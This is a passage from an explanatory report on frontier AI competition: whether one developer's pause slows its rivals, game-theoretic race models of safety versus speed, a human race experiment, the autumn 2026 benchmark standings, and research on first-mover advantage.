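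An advance by one company can push its competitors to work harder. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, Google's management declared a "code red", announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI and put its technology into the Bing search engine. Baidu released a chatbot in March 2023.

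Google learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot. It can't have learned much about how to build one, because its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and it already had a conversational model called LaMDA. ChatGPT wasn't even OpenAI's most capable model, since GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A release can therefore speed up the field without containing any new capability, so postponing one may slow the frontier more than the delay's direct effect on research suggests.

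Rivals also reacted to R1 within days. Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases, and on 31 January the company launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model that people could use for free. But a company can only bring forward a model that is nearly finished. The effect of competition on how soon it trains its next model takes much longer to appear and is harder to trace to a particular rival.

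People can easily mistake a release for a reaction to a competitor. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a half-price model, on 26 October, two days before Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* gives these dates but still describes Terra as OpenAI's answer to Carbon. OpenAI may have expected Carbon, but it had certainly planned a cheaper model before the announcement.

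If the leader paused, its rivals might slow down because it was no longer pulling away, or speed up because they saw a chance to take first place. If the follower in the example worked a third faster during the leader's six-month pause, it would make eight months' worth of progress, and the frontier would be only one month behind where it would have been without the pause. In economists' formal models of such responses, the outcome depends on how far apart the competitors are.

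When one developer succeeds, investors can put more money into all of them, as they did after ChatGPT. DeepSeek's R1 had a more mixed effect. It seemed to show that developers could manage with fewer chips, and on 27 January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a one-day record. But Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon later planned to spend more on data centres that year, because cheap reasoning models gave them more uses for chips and they didn't want to fall behind.

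It's harder to predict how investors would respond to a voluntary pause. They might move their money to a competitor, which would then speed up. Or they might expect stricter rules for the whole industry and become more cautious about investing in any of it. No leading developer has paused for long enough to show how investors would react.

Employees who want to work at the frontier may leave a company that pauses, and they take their knowledge with them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them. They weren't reacting to a pause, and nearly all of them stayed once Altman returned, but the episode shows how quickly a rival could acquire most of a laboratory's expertise. A pause might also attract people, since some researchers prefer a cautious employer.

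A company that owns its chips can keep others from using them by leaving them idle, but if a company gives up rented chips, the supplier will look for another customer. Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google, so a long pause at Anthropic could leave Google with more computing power for Gemini. Anthropic could prevent that by continuing to pay for the chips and using them for safety research or to serve customers.

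There is much better evidence that one developer's advances speed up the others than that its restraint slows them down, and the first effect doesn't imply the second. Google had discovered a market by early 2023 and would still have known about it if OpenAI had stopped work. A developer also can't take back a method it has published. Keeping quiet about a new idea probably slows rivals more than pausing after everyone has seen it.

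### Must a cautious developer stay at the frontier?

Anthropic's founders wanted to make AI safer by building it themselves. In his November essay, Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top," in which other companies adopt a careful developer's published safety techniques and have a reason to match the good practices that attract talented people to it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

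Amodei acknowledges a conflict in this strategy. The leading company can pull the others upwards more strongly, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its principles.

Grace reports the writer Scott Alexander's version of a related argument, that people who criticise AI research will mostly discourage the most careful companies, and the reckless ones will get there first. The maximum rule gives this argument some force. If a careful company with a six-week lead stops for a year, it delays the frontier by only six weeks, and then another company takes the lead. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much more careful the company is than its successor, and on what anyone does with the six weeks.

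The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's racing pushes others to race too, both towards safety and towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the gains in safety justify the race to superintelligence. He also points out that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent without the lead, though less powerfully.

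The maximum rule supports thezvi's point about second place. A company two months behind the leader doesn't directly move the frontier, yet its models are nearly as useful for safety research, and it can still hire good people and testify to legislatures. Being a few weeks ahead probably adds much less to a company's influence than having a competitive model at all. But a company can't aim precisely for second place when it doesn't know what its rivals have in-house. Even staying two months behind takes revenue, and the company might fall much further back if customers left.

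By the same reasoning, a company tied for first place does little to advance the frontier directly, because the frontier would be in almost the same place without it. If Anthropic has accelerated the field, it must have done so mainly by inspiring and alarming its competitors, or during periods when it was ahead of them.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's September promise to admit independent evaluators, although Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead at the time. Astra scored two points higher than Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index. This suggests that a developer can set an example without being the clear leader. However, thezvi complains that the companies, wanting to protect their intellectual property, haven't given evaluators everything they promised. A race to the top can reward companies more for announcing a good practice than for carrying it out.

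Amodei's recruitment story is harder to assess because it supports his own strategy. Thezvi notes that candidates who want to work at Anthropic also have an incentive to praise its principles. Other companies might then overestimate how much those principles matter to recruits, though that mistake would usually do more good than harm.

### The frontier in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in August and September 2026, while Google was trying to catch up. In September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported that Google had fallen behind both companies. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Google released the model publicly two weeks later. At the end of October it released Carbon, again to cyber defenders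 first. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Carbon's wider release to 10 November and lists two more Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon, over the next eight days.

The scores below come from Epoch's October index and an Artificial Analysis index, which Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) and PYMNTS reported. The two indexes' scales aren't comparable.

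| Model | First available | Epoch | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 157 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 166 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 169 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 169 | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 166 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | – | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | – | 65 |

The top score on Epoch's index did not rise for about seven weeks after Astra's release. At the usual rate, it would have risen by about two points. Opus 5.5 equalled Astra's score, and Google made by far the largest gain, nine points, but remained below the leaders. Google's gain still reduced the delay that OpenAI and Anthropic could have achieved by stopping together.

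Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index by a single point, but held it for less than two weeks before Fable 5.2 beat Carbon by six. In mid-November Hong found Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra also led a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which describes the benchmark, calls Google's Neon an impressive improvement but overrated. Google still led on some tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Carbon scored 53.9% on a test of business workflows, ahead of Fable 5.2's 51.4%.

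The two companies that had held back were also the ones that advanced the frontier in November, but their pauses may still have had an effect. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, which suggests that Anthropic had done much of the pretraining before the pauses began. Fable 5.2 might have been better or arrived sooner without the pause, but a pause in September is more likely to affect the models of 2027.

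A single season is also too short for the available measures to show a slowdown reliably. If the frontier had stopped completely for three months, the top score on Epoch's index would have been three and a half points below its trend, but Epoch's estimate for Astra alone changed by three points between September and October, when the model was already on sale.

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run should be a better test, because it has a known length and affects a whole model. Under the maximum rule, the delay can set the frontier back six weeks only if Anthropic would otherwise have been at least six weeks ahead when that model was ready. If OpenAI or Google has an equally good model by then, the delay will set back only Anthropic.

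## Do rivals slow down when one developer does?

The maximum rule treats each developer's speed as fixed, but companies choose their speed partly by watching their competitors. Game theorists have built simplified models of how competitors in an AI race would respond to one another. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. These models can show what would have to be true for a rival to follow a company that slows down, to ignore it, or to speed up, but they can't forecast what OpenAI or Google will do, because most of their numbers are assumptions.

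### How a prize for coming first erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

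Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up is therefore better off losing if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. If *s* is higher, the runner-up gains by lowering its own safety level enough to overtake the leader.

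Suppose a leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival that considers losing as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). The leader can justify a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival minded losing half as much, the leader could double its safety level. A larger lead would also let the leader be safer. But caution beyond this limit makes the rival more reckless, and the leader cannot win the rival's cooperation because each team chooses only once.

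### When the leader waits and the follower races

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from Amodei's call for pacing and ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without government help. The companies they study can change speed at any time.

Each company develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits for good. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger until safety knowledge catches up with the existing models.

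Until a disaster happens, the first company earns profit at a rate of exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two companies' capabilities. Its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the *racing* strategy, companies always develop at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader goes beyond the safety threshold only as far as suits it, then waits. Once the companies are level at the threshold, both advance at speed *g*.

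The cooperative strategy lets the follower race because only the frontier creates danger in this model. The follower adds none until it catches up, and meanwhile its profits grow. The leader gives up its lead because it expects its rival to slow down once they are level. If either company later broke away, it would gain almost no lead, because its rival would see the move and race right behind it.

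Whether pacing lasts depends on the *hazard*, λ, the risk of disaster per unit of time spent above the safety threshold. If the risk grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert it to an equivalent constant rate. The middle column below uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½.

| Hazard | In the example | Strategies that can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
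| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each company gets when both race instead of both slowing down. If the hazard is smaller than that, both companies prefer to race, and neither would agree to slow down. The upper limit is the profit growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than that, even a leader whose rival will never slow down gains from a short period of safety before it resumes racing.

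Between the limits, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead, exactly at the safety threshold. If the leader slows and the follower keeps racing after it catches up, the leader's total payoff is 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A leader that expects this will race, even though slowing would reduce its payoff by only 1.5%. If both companies started level, pacing would be worth 16% more to each than racing, but both could still race because each expected the other to.

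An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart at first, because in both the follower races until it catches up. If Google had kept training at full speed while OpenAI and Anthropic paused, that alone wouldn't have shown that it would refuse to slow down once it caught up. The companies' expectations about what happens after the follower catches up matter more than what it does during the pause.

Pacing also depends on where the companies start. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, even companies following the pacing strategy will race, because pausing would mean giving up years of growth while remaining in danger for most of that time. Under this model, people who think safety research is already hopelessly behind therefore have the least reason to expect voluntary restraint.

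### Hidden models

Immediate retaliation is possible only if companies can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A company that secretly races for that long builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If the lag is six months and the safe speed, *g*, is half of full speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can respond by racing, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap.

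Pacing fails with any lag if the hazard is below the lower limit, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard is constant and the other numbers from the example stay the same, the longest tolerable lag is about seven times as long with a hazard of 0.9 as with 0.6. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the companies are only just worried enough to cooperate.

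Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company, like METR's at Anthropic, could shorten the effective lag. That would work only if the evaluators' findings reached the company's rivals, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that some of the information that would reassure a rival could also help that rival move faster. Evaluators might avoid this problem by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without explaining how its models work.

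The model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. Unreleased systems help build their successors, so secret progress is more rewarding than the model assumes. They can also cause harm, which makes cheating riskier for the company that does it.

Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, and it has no other use for the information because it never gets to respond to what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can respond to each other, so openness deters cheating. That assumption fits companies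 that release models every few weeks better than a single choice does, although publishing capability scores with no agreement to enforce might still intensify a race.

### What one more month has to be worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much safety a month's delay must add before a company accepts it. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout.

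A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer with dangerous models. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period, and a total of *H* gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). The *value of a month*, *V*, is how much *H* falls if all the companies take one more month. If *V* is 1%, *H* falls by 0.01, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1% of its current level.

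If there is no catastrophe, half of the industry's value goes to the company that wins a commercial prize, and the companies share the rest equally. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level.

If three companies are evenly matched, arriving a month earlier raises one company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which increases its expected payoff by 2.5%. Getting the money a month sooner adds another 0.25%, so a month's delay costs the company 2.75% of its expected payoff. But a company that slows alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove by slowing together, so it accepts the delay only if *V* is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

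The general condition for a racing company is

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, which gives 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

If a common rule delays everyone by a month, nobody's odds of winning change, and the companies get the whole reduction in hazard. The condition becomes *V* = *r*, so the month has to be worth only 0.25%, one thirty-third of what a racing company requires. In the main version of the model, each month of delay is worth less than the one before, so companies under a common rule keep slowing long after racing companies would have stopped.

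| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost stops capability research. The companies still finish because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, each company has nearly 3,000 times its original computing power, so 0.06% of that is more than it started with. Smaller cuts cause much less delay. Halving the research share to 25% delays the end of the period by only about four months.

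The common rule maximises the companies' combined payoff. Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would be a reason to go even more slowly, and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would be a reason to go faster.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one company commits itself to a lower research share and the other two respond in their own interest.

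| Restrained company's research share | Each rival's share | Catastrophe probability | If all three had to use the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In this model, rivals slow down only slightly. Even if one company nearly stops its research, the others reduce their share only from 50% to 35%. They then finish after about 20 months instead of 18, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. The restrained company loses almost any chance of the prize, while the frontier is delayed by two months and safety improves by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule.

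That quarter is probably too generous. Gan assumes that each company's work carries a third of the danger, so one company can reduce the total by stopping even if nobody follows. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the catastrophe probability would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that all the danger comes from the frontier, so a company that drops out of a tie for first place removes none of it. If the rivals in Gan's model slowed to 35% but only the frontier were dangerous, the probability would fall only to about 71%.

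The better assumption depends on the kind of danger. If three companies each run poorly controlled agents, any of them could have a serious accident, even one whose models are a few months behind. If the main threat is a capability that nobody has reached yet, the leading company matters most.

When one company slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. Extra effort can then gain them more because they face fewer strong competitors, which encourages them to speed up. But a company that expects to win a valuable prize also has reason to slow down, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe and an extra percentage point in its chance of winning adds proportionally less to what it already expects to gain.

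Gan finds that when one of *N* evenly matched companies slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each company is guaranteed, and speed up if it is worth less. With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows a little. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the guaranteed value, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main example has three companies and a ratio of exactly three, so a small slowdown by one company has almost no effect on the others. Rivals are therefore more likely to match a voluntary slowdown when there are two companies than when there are many.

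### More competitors

More competitors also make each company less willing to wait. In Gan's model, the value a month of waiting must have before a racing company accepts it rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two companies would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and take almost 28 months. Four would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months.

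Gan assumes that each new company brings its own computing power instead of taking chips from the others, and that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many companies share it. Both assumptions affect these results. If each additional company instead adds danger of its own, existing companies may become more cautious as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

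Armstrong and colleagues usually find the same effect. If nobody knows any team's capability, the safety level is μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and capabilities range from 0 to μ. If μ and *e* are both 1, safety falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.2 with five. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals, so it has less reason to take them.

An exception arises when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. This seems unlikely to apply to today's frontier companies, which constantly compare their models with each other's.

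### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to make the model produce that figure. The 8.3% is therefore what a month must be worth if companies would really race that hard, and nobody has measured it. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the same assumptions.

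The level of danger matters most. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a month must be worth only 1.7% to a racing company, about seven times what it must be worth under a common rule. A common rule would then reduce the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, no value of κ makes companies choose the assumed research share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although the researchers weren't asked to assume development at full speed.

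The share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule that is due to the prize also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. If Gan first stops speed from affecting the prize, 91% of the gap disappears. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger its own research creates, then stopping speed from affecting the prize closes only 39%. The two causes multiply each other, so neither has a single correct share. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap on average.

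Halving κ, the strength of the link between speed and the prize, cuts the research share from 50% to 8% and lengthens the period from 18 months to 29. A lower κ would describe a market where customers readily switch to a company that arrives late.

Delay helps in the model only because safety researchers learn something each month. If they learned nothing, delay would prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and companies wouldn't slow down even under a common rule. The calibration also stops holding if development at full speed would take less than about 13 months, because rushing through such a short, dangerous period avoids a lot of exposure. The 8.3% figure may therefore not apply if AI research automates itself within a year.

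Gan also leaves out the money companies earn from customers during the contest. A company can use computing power it takes away from research to serve more customers, so the model probably overstates what a company loses by slowing. The comparison between one company slowing alone and a common rule is more reliable than any individual number, because it follows from two features of the contest: a company that slows alone gives up some of its chance of winning, and it can't remove the danger its rivals create.

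### Would a voluntary slowdown hold?

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common-rule pace would fail, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies can keep to a safe pace without a rule if the hazard is high enough. Their results differ mainly because companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and can't punish a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can react at once. One of the agreements they describe is just a promise to keep to the safe pace until somebody departs from it, and to race forever afterwards.

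Real companies fall somewhere in between. They can change their plans, but training a new model takes months, and they learn about a rival's progress late. A company's threat to race forever if a rival cheats may not be believable, since after discovering the cheating it would still prefer to return to a safe pace if it could. Voluntary pacing seems possible between two companies that can inspect each other and are both seriously worried about losing everything, but much less likely among five companies with secret models and different opinions about the risk.

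The models also differ on what happens when safety research improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier because companies give up less speed by staying safe. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the earlier example, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.1 instead of 0.5. But if the danger grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk however close *g* comes to full speed.

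In Gan's model, companies respond to better safety research by racing harder. If safety researchers learn 25% faster, the companies raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if the companies had kept their original pace. No speed is completely safe in this model, so better safety research makes every speed less dangerous and reduces the added risk of going faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can avoid all danger by staying at the threshold, and better safety research means they give up less by doing so.

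Gan finds that if every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would choose the common-rule pace even without a rule. Anthropic argues the opposite, that secrecy keeps rivals from going faster. Both could be right, because published methods make research more productive while giving companies less reason to fund it. But Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication. A company that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, and foreign competitors could use the findings without publishing their own.

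### How people behave in a simple race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can trade safety for speed. They paired participants recruited online, with each playing a company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

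The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds at the 60% level had a 30% chance of losing everything.

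The researchers had registered their two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were nearly identical at 56.4% and 55.8%. The rate was higher, 64.0%, when the maximum risk was 10%, a level the researchers added after seeing how the first participants behaved. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict how they played, and it didn't.

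The game's rules may explain why a high maximum risk deterred people so little. Even a tiny lead wins the whole prize, so a little risk can be worthwhile even when constant risk-taking would be disastrous. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, with a 10% chance of losing it, for an expected 99 units.

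Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed the choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in a version of the analysis that left out interactions between the factors. They tended to copy Safe choices too, a hint that one player's restraint can encourage the other's.

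The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. In the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, the effects of the opponent's last choice and of position both narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The researchers describe these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

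The experiment also differs from the theoretical models in that a setback hurt only the winner, so players' only reason to fear their opponent's risk-taking was that they might lose the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader waits because a disaster would ruin both companies, and it expects its rival to slow down for the same reason. Players in the experiment also couldn't stop, because even a Safe choice moved them forward at two-thirds of the Unsafe speed.

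*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with frontier language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme and less varied policies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human players. A closer test of pacing would have people play with a shared risk of losing everything, let the leader pause, and hide each player's latest moves from the others for a few rounds.

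## When does a company gain by waiting while others ship first?

In the race models, companies slow down because a catastrophe would end their profits. A company can also have ordinary commercial reasons to launch late. It may still earn good money from an older product, worry that a faulty launch will bring lawsuits, or expect to copy the pioneer for a fraction of the cost. A delay makes sense only if such reasons outweigh the *first-mover advantage*, the extra profit a company makes by launching before its rivals.

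### How much is it worth to be first?

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that companies should enter a market first. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the evidence in 1988 and found it weak. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* lists the three sources of advantage they thought worth studying: keeping a technical lead, taking scarce resources such as the best shop sites, and winning customers who don't want to switch later.

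Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, also described what late entrants gain. They benefit from the pioneer's investments without paying for them, and they can wait until they know which technology works and what customers want. An abrupt change in technology gives them a new chance to enter the market, and established companies are often slow to adapt.

An AI developer could benefit from being first in three ways. A better model helps its researchers build the next one, early revenue pays for scarce chips, and customers who have built software around one model have some trouble switching to another. The developer can get the help with research without releasing the model, but not the other two benefits.

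Most of the early evidence for a first-mover advantage came from a database in which companies reported whether they were pioneers. The pioneers in it had an average market share of about 29%. However, 52% of the companies called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market, and the database left out pioneers that had gone out of business. For *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead searched old articles and books to find which company had sold each product first. They covered 36 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders, and counted a pioneer as a failure if it had stopped selling the product under its original brand. They also tracked the *early leader* in each category, the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

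| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. In personal computers, for example, MITS was first in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market when Golder and Tellis did their research.

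The comparison makes waiting look better than it is. Early leaders are by definition companies that beat their competitors, while the pioneers include every company that was first. A company that waited 13 years and then sold almost nothing is in neither group. The pioneers' record is more reliable, especially since Golder and Tellis deliberately included categories with famous pioneers or long-lasting leaders. But they measured market share, and a pioneer may have made a lot of money before it failed. In the post-war categories, the typical pioneer led for five years.

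Later research mostly weakened the case for going first. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 1997 analysis by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon, who found that studies were far more likely to report an advantage to going first if they measured market share. When they excluded those studies and some others with questionable designs, they found no evidence of an advantage. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first reduced long-term profits on average.

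The speed of change seems to matter a lot. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that pioneers do best when both the market and the technology change slowly. A 2016 study of European mobile phone companies supports their argument. The pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

Lieberman now thinks large companies should probably follow quickly after a pioneer, while small start-ups have little choice but to pioneer a market or niche. He doesn't recommend following late.

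This research suggests that launching first brings an AI company little lasting benefit, because AI changes quickly and the top model usually keeps its place for only about seven weeks. But the gaps between pioneers and followers were usually years, so the research can't show how much a short delay would hurt a company. Unlike dishwashers and razors, AI models may also increasingly help to design their successors. If they do, a technical lead could last longer than it did in those markets.

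### Why established companies wait until a rival threatens them

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a company with a profitable product gains less from a new one than a newcomer would, because the new product takes sales from the old. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. If the company earns 10 a year from its old product and would earn 12 from the new one instead, launching adds only 2.

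*Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) gives a possible example from medicine. A scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a protein that helped the body retain the anaemia drug EPO, so patients would need less of it. The laboratory offered the invention to drug companies, including Amgen, which held the main patents on EPO. A member of the laboratory's licensing staff said unofficially that Amgen wasn't interested because it would have sold less EPO.

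Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow in 1982 that an incumbent may not be able to keep its old profits. Suppose an entrant would otherwise launch the new product and leave the incumbent with 4. By launching first and keeping the entrant out, the incumbent earns 12, a gain of 8. The entrant might earn only 6, because it would share the market. Competition usually lowers an industry's total profit, in this case from 12 to 10, so the incumbent has more to gain by keeping its monopoly than the entrant has by ending it. Economists call this motive *pre-emption*.

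The incumbent's decision therefore depends on the probability *p* that a rival enters. Launching first is worth 2 + 6*p*, so if the launch costs 5, the incumbent should wait if *p* is below one half. Incumbents in this position delay until a rival is likely to enter, then hurry to launch.

Pre-emption works only if the launch keeps the entrant out. If the entrant would enter the market anyway and the incumbent would then earn 6 from its new product, launching would again add only 2.

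Jennifer Reinganum added another qualification in 1983. Companies usually spend on research to improve their chances, without knowing who will succeed or when, whereas Gilbert and Newbery had assumed that the company willing to pay most for an innovation would certainly get it. Suppose the innovation would give its inventor the whole market, worth 120, and leave the other company with nothing. While the search continues, the incumbent can still sell its old product, so its position is worth, say, 70, and the entrant's is worth 40. Raising the chance of succeeding now by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.5 to the incumbent and 0.8 to the entrant. The entrant has more reason to spend on research, even though each would lose everything if the other succeeded. This reasoning applies best to radical innovations. If the old product would keep much of its value, the incumbent's incentive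 to pre-empt the entrant can still be stronger.

Hard disk drives are a good test because smaller models replaced older ones every few years. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2013), a draft of a later article, Igami found that only about half of the established manufacturers ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than the new companies.

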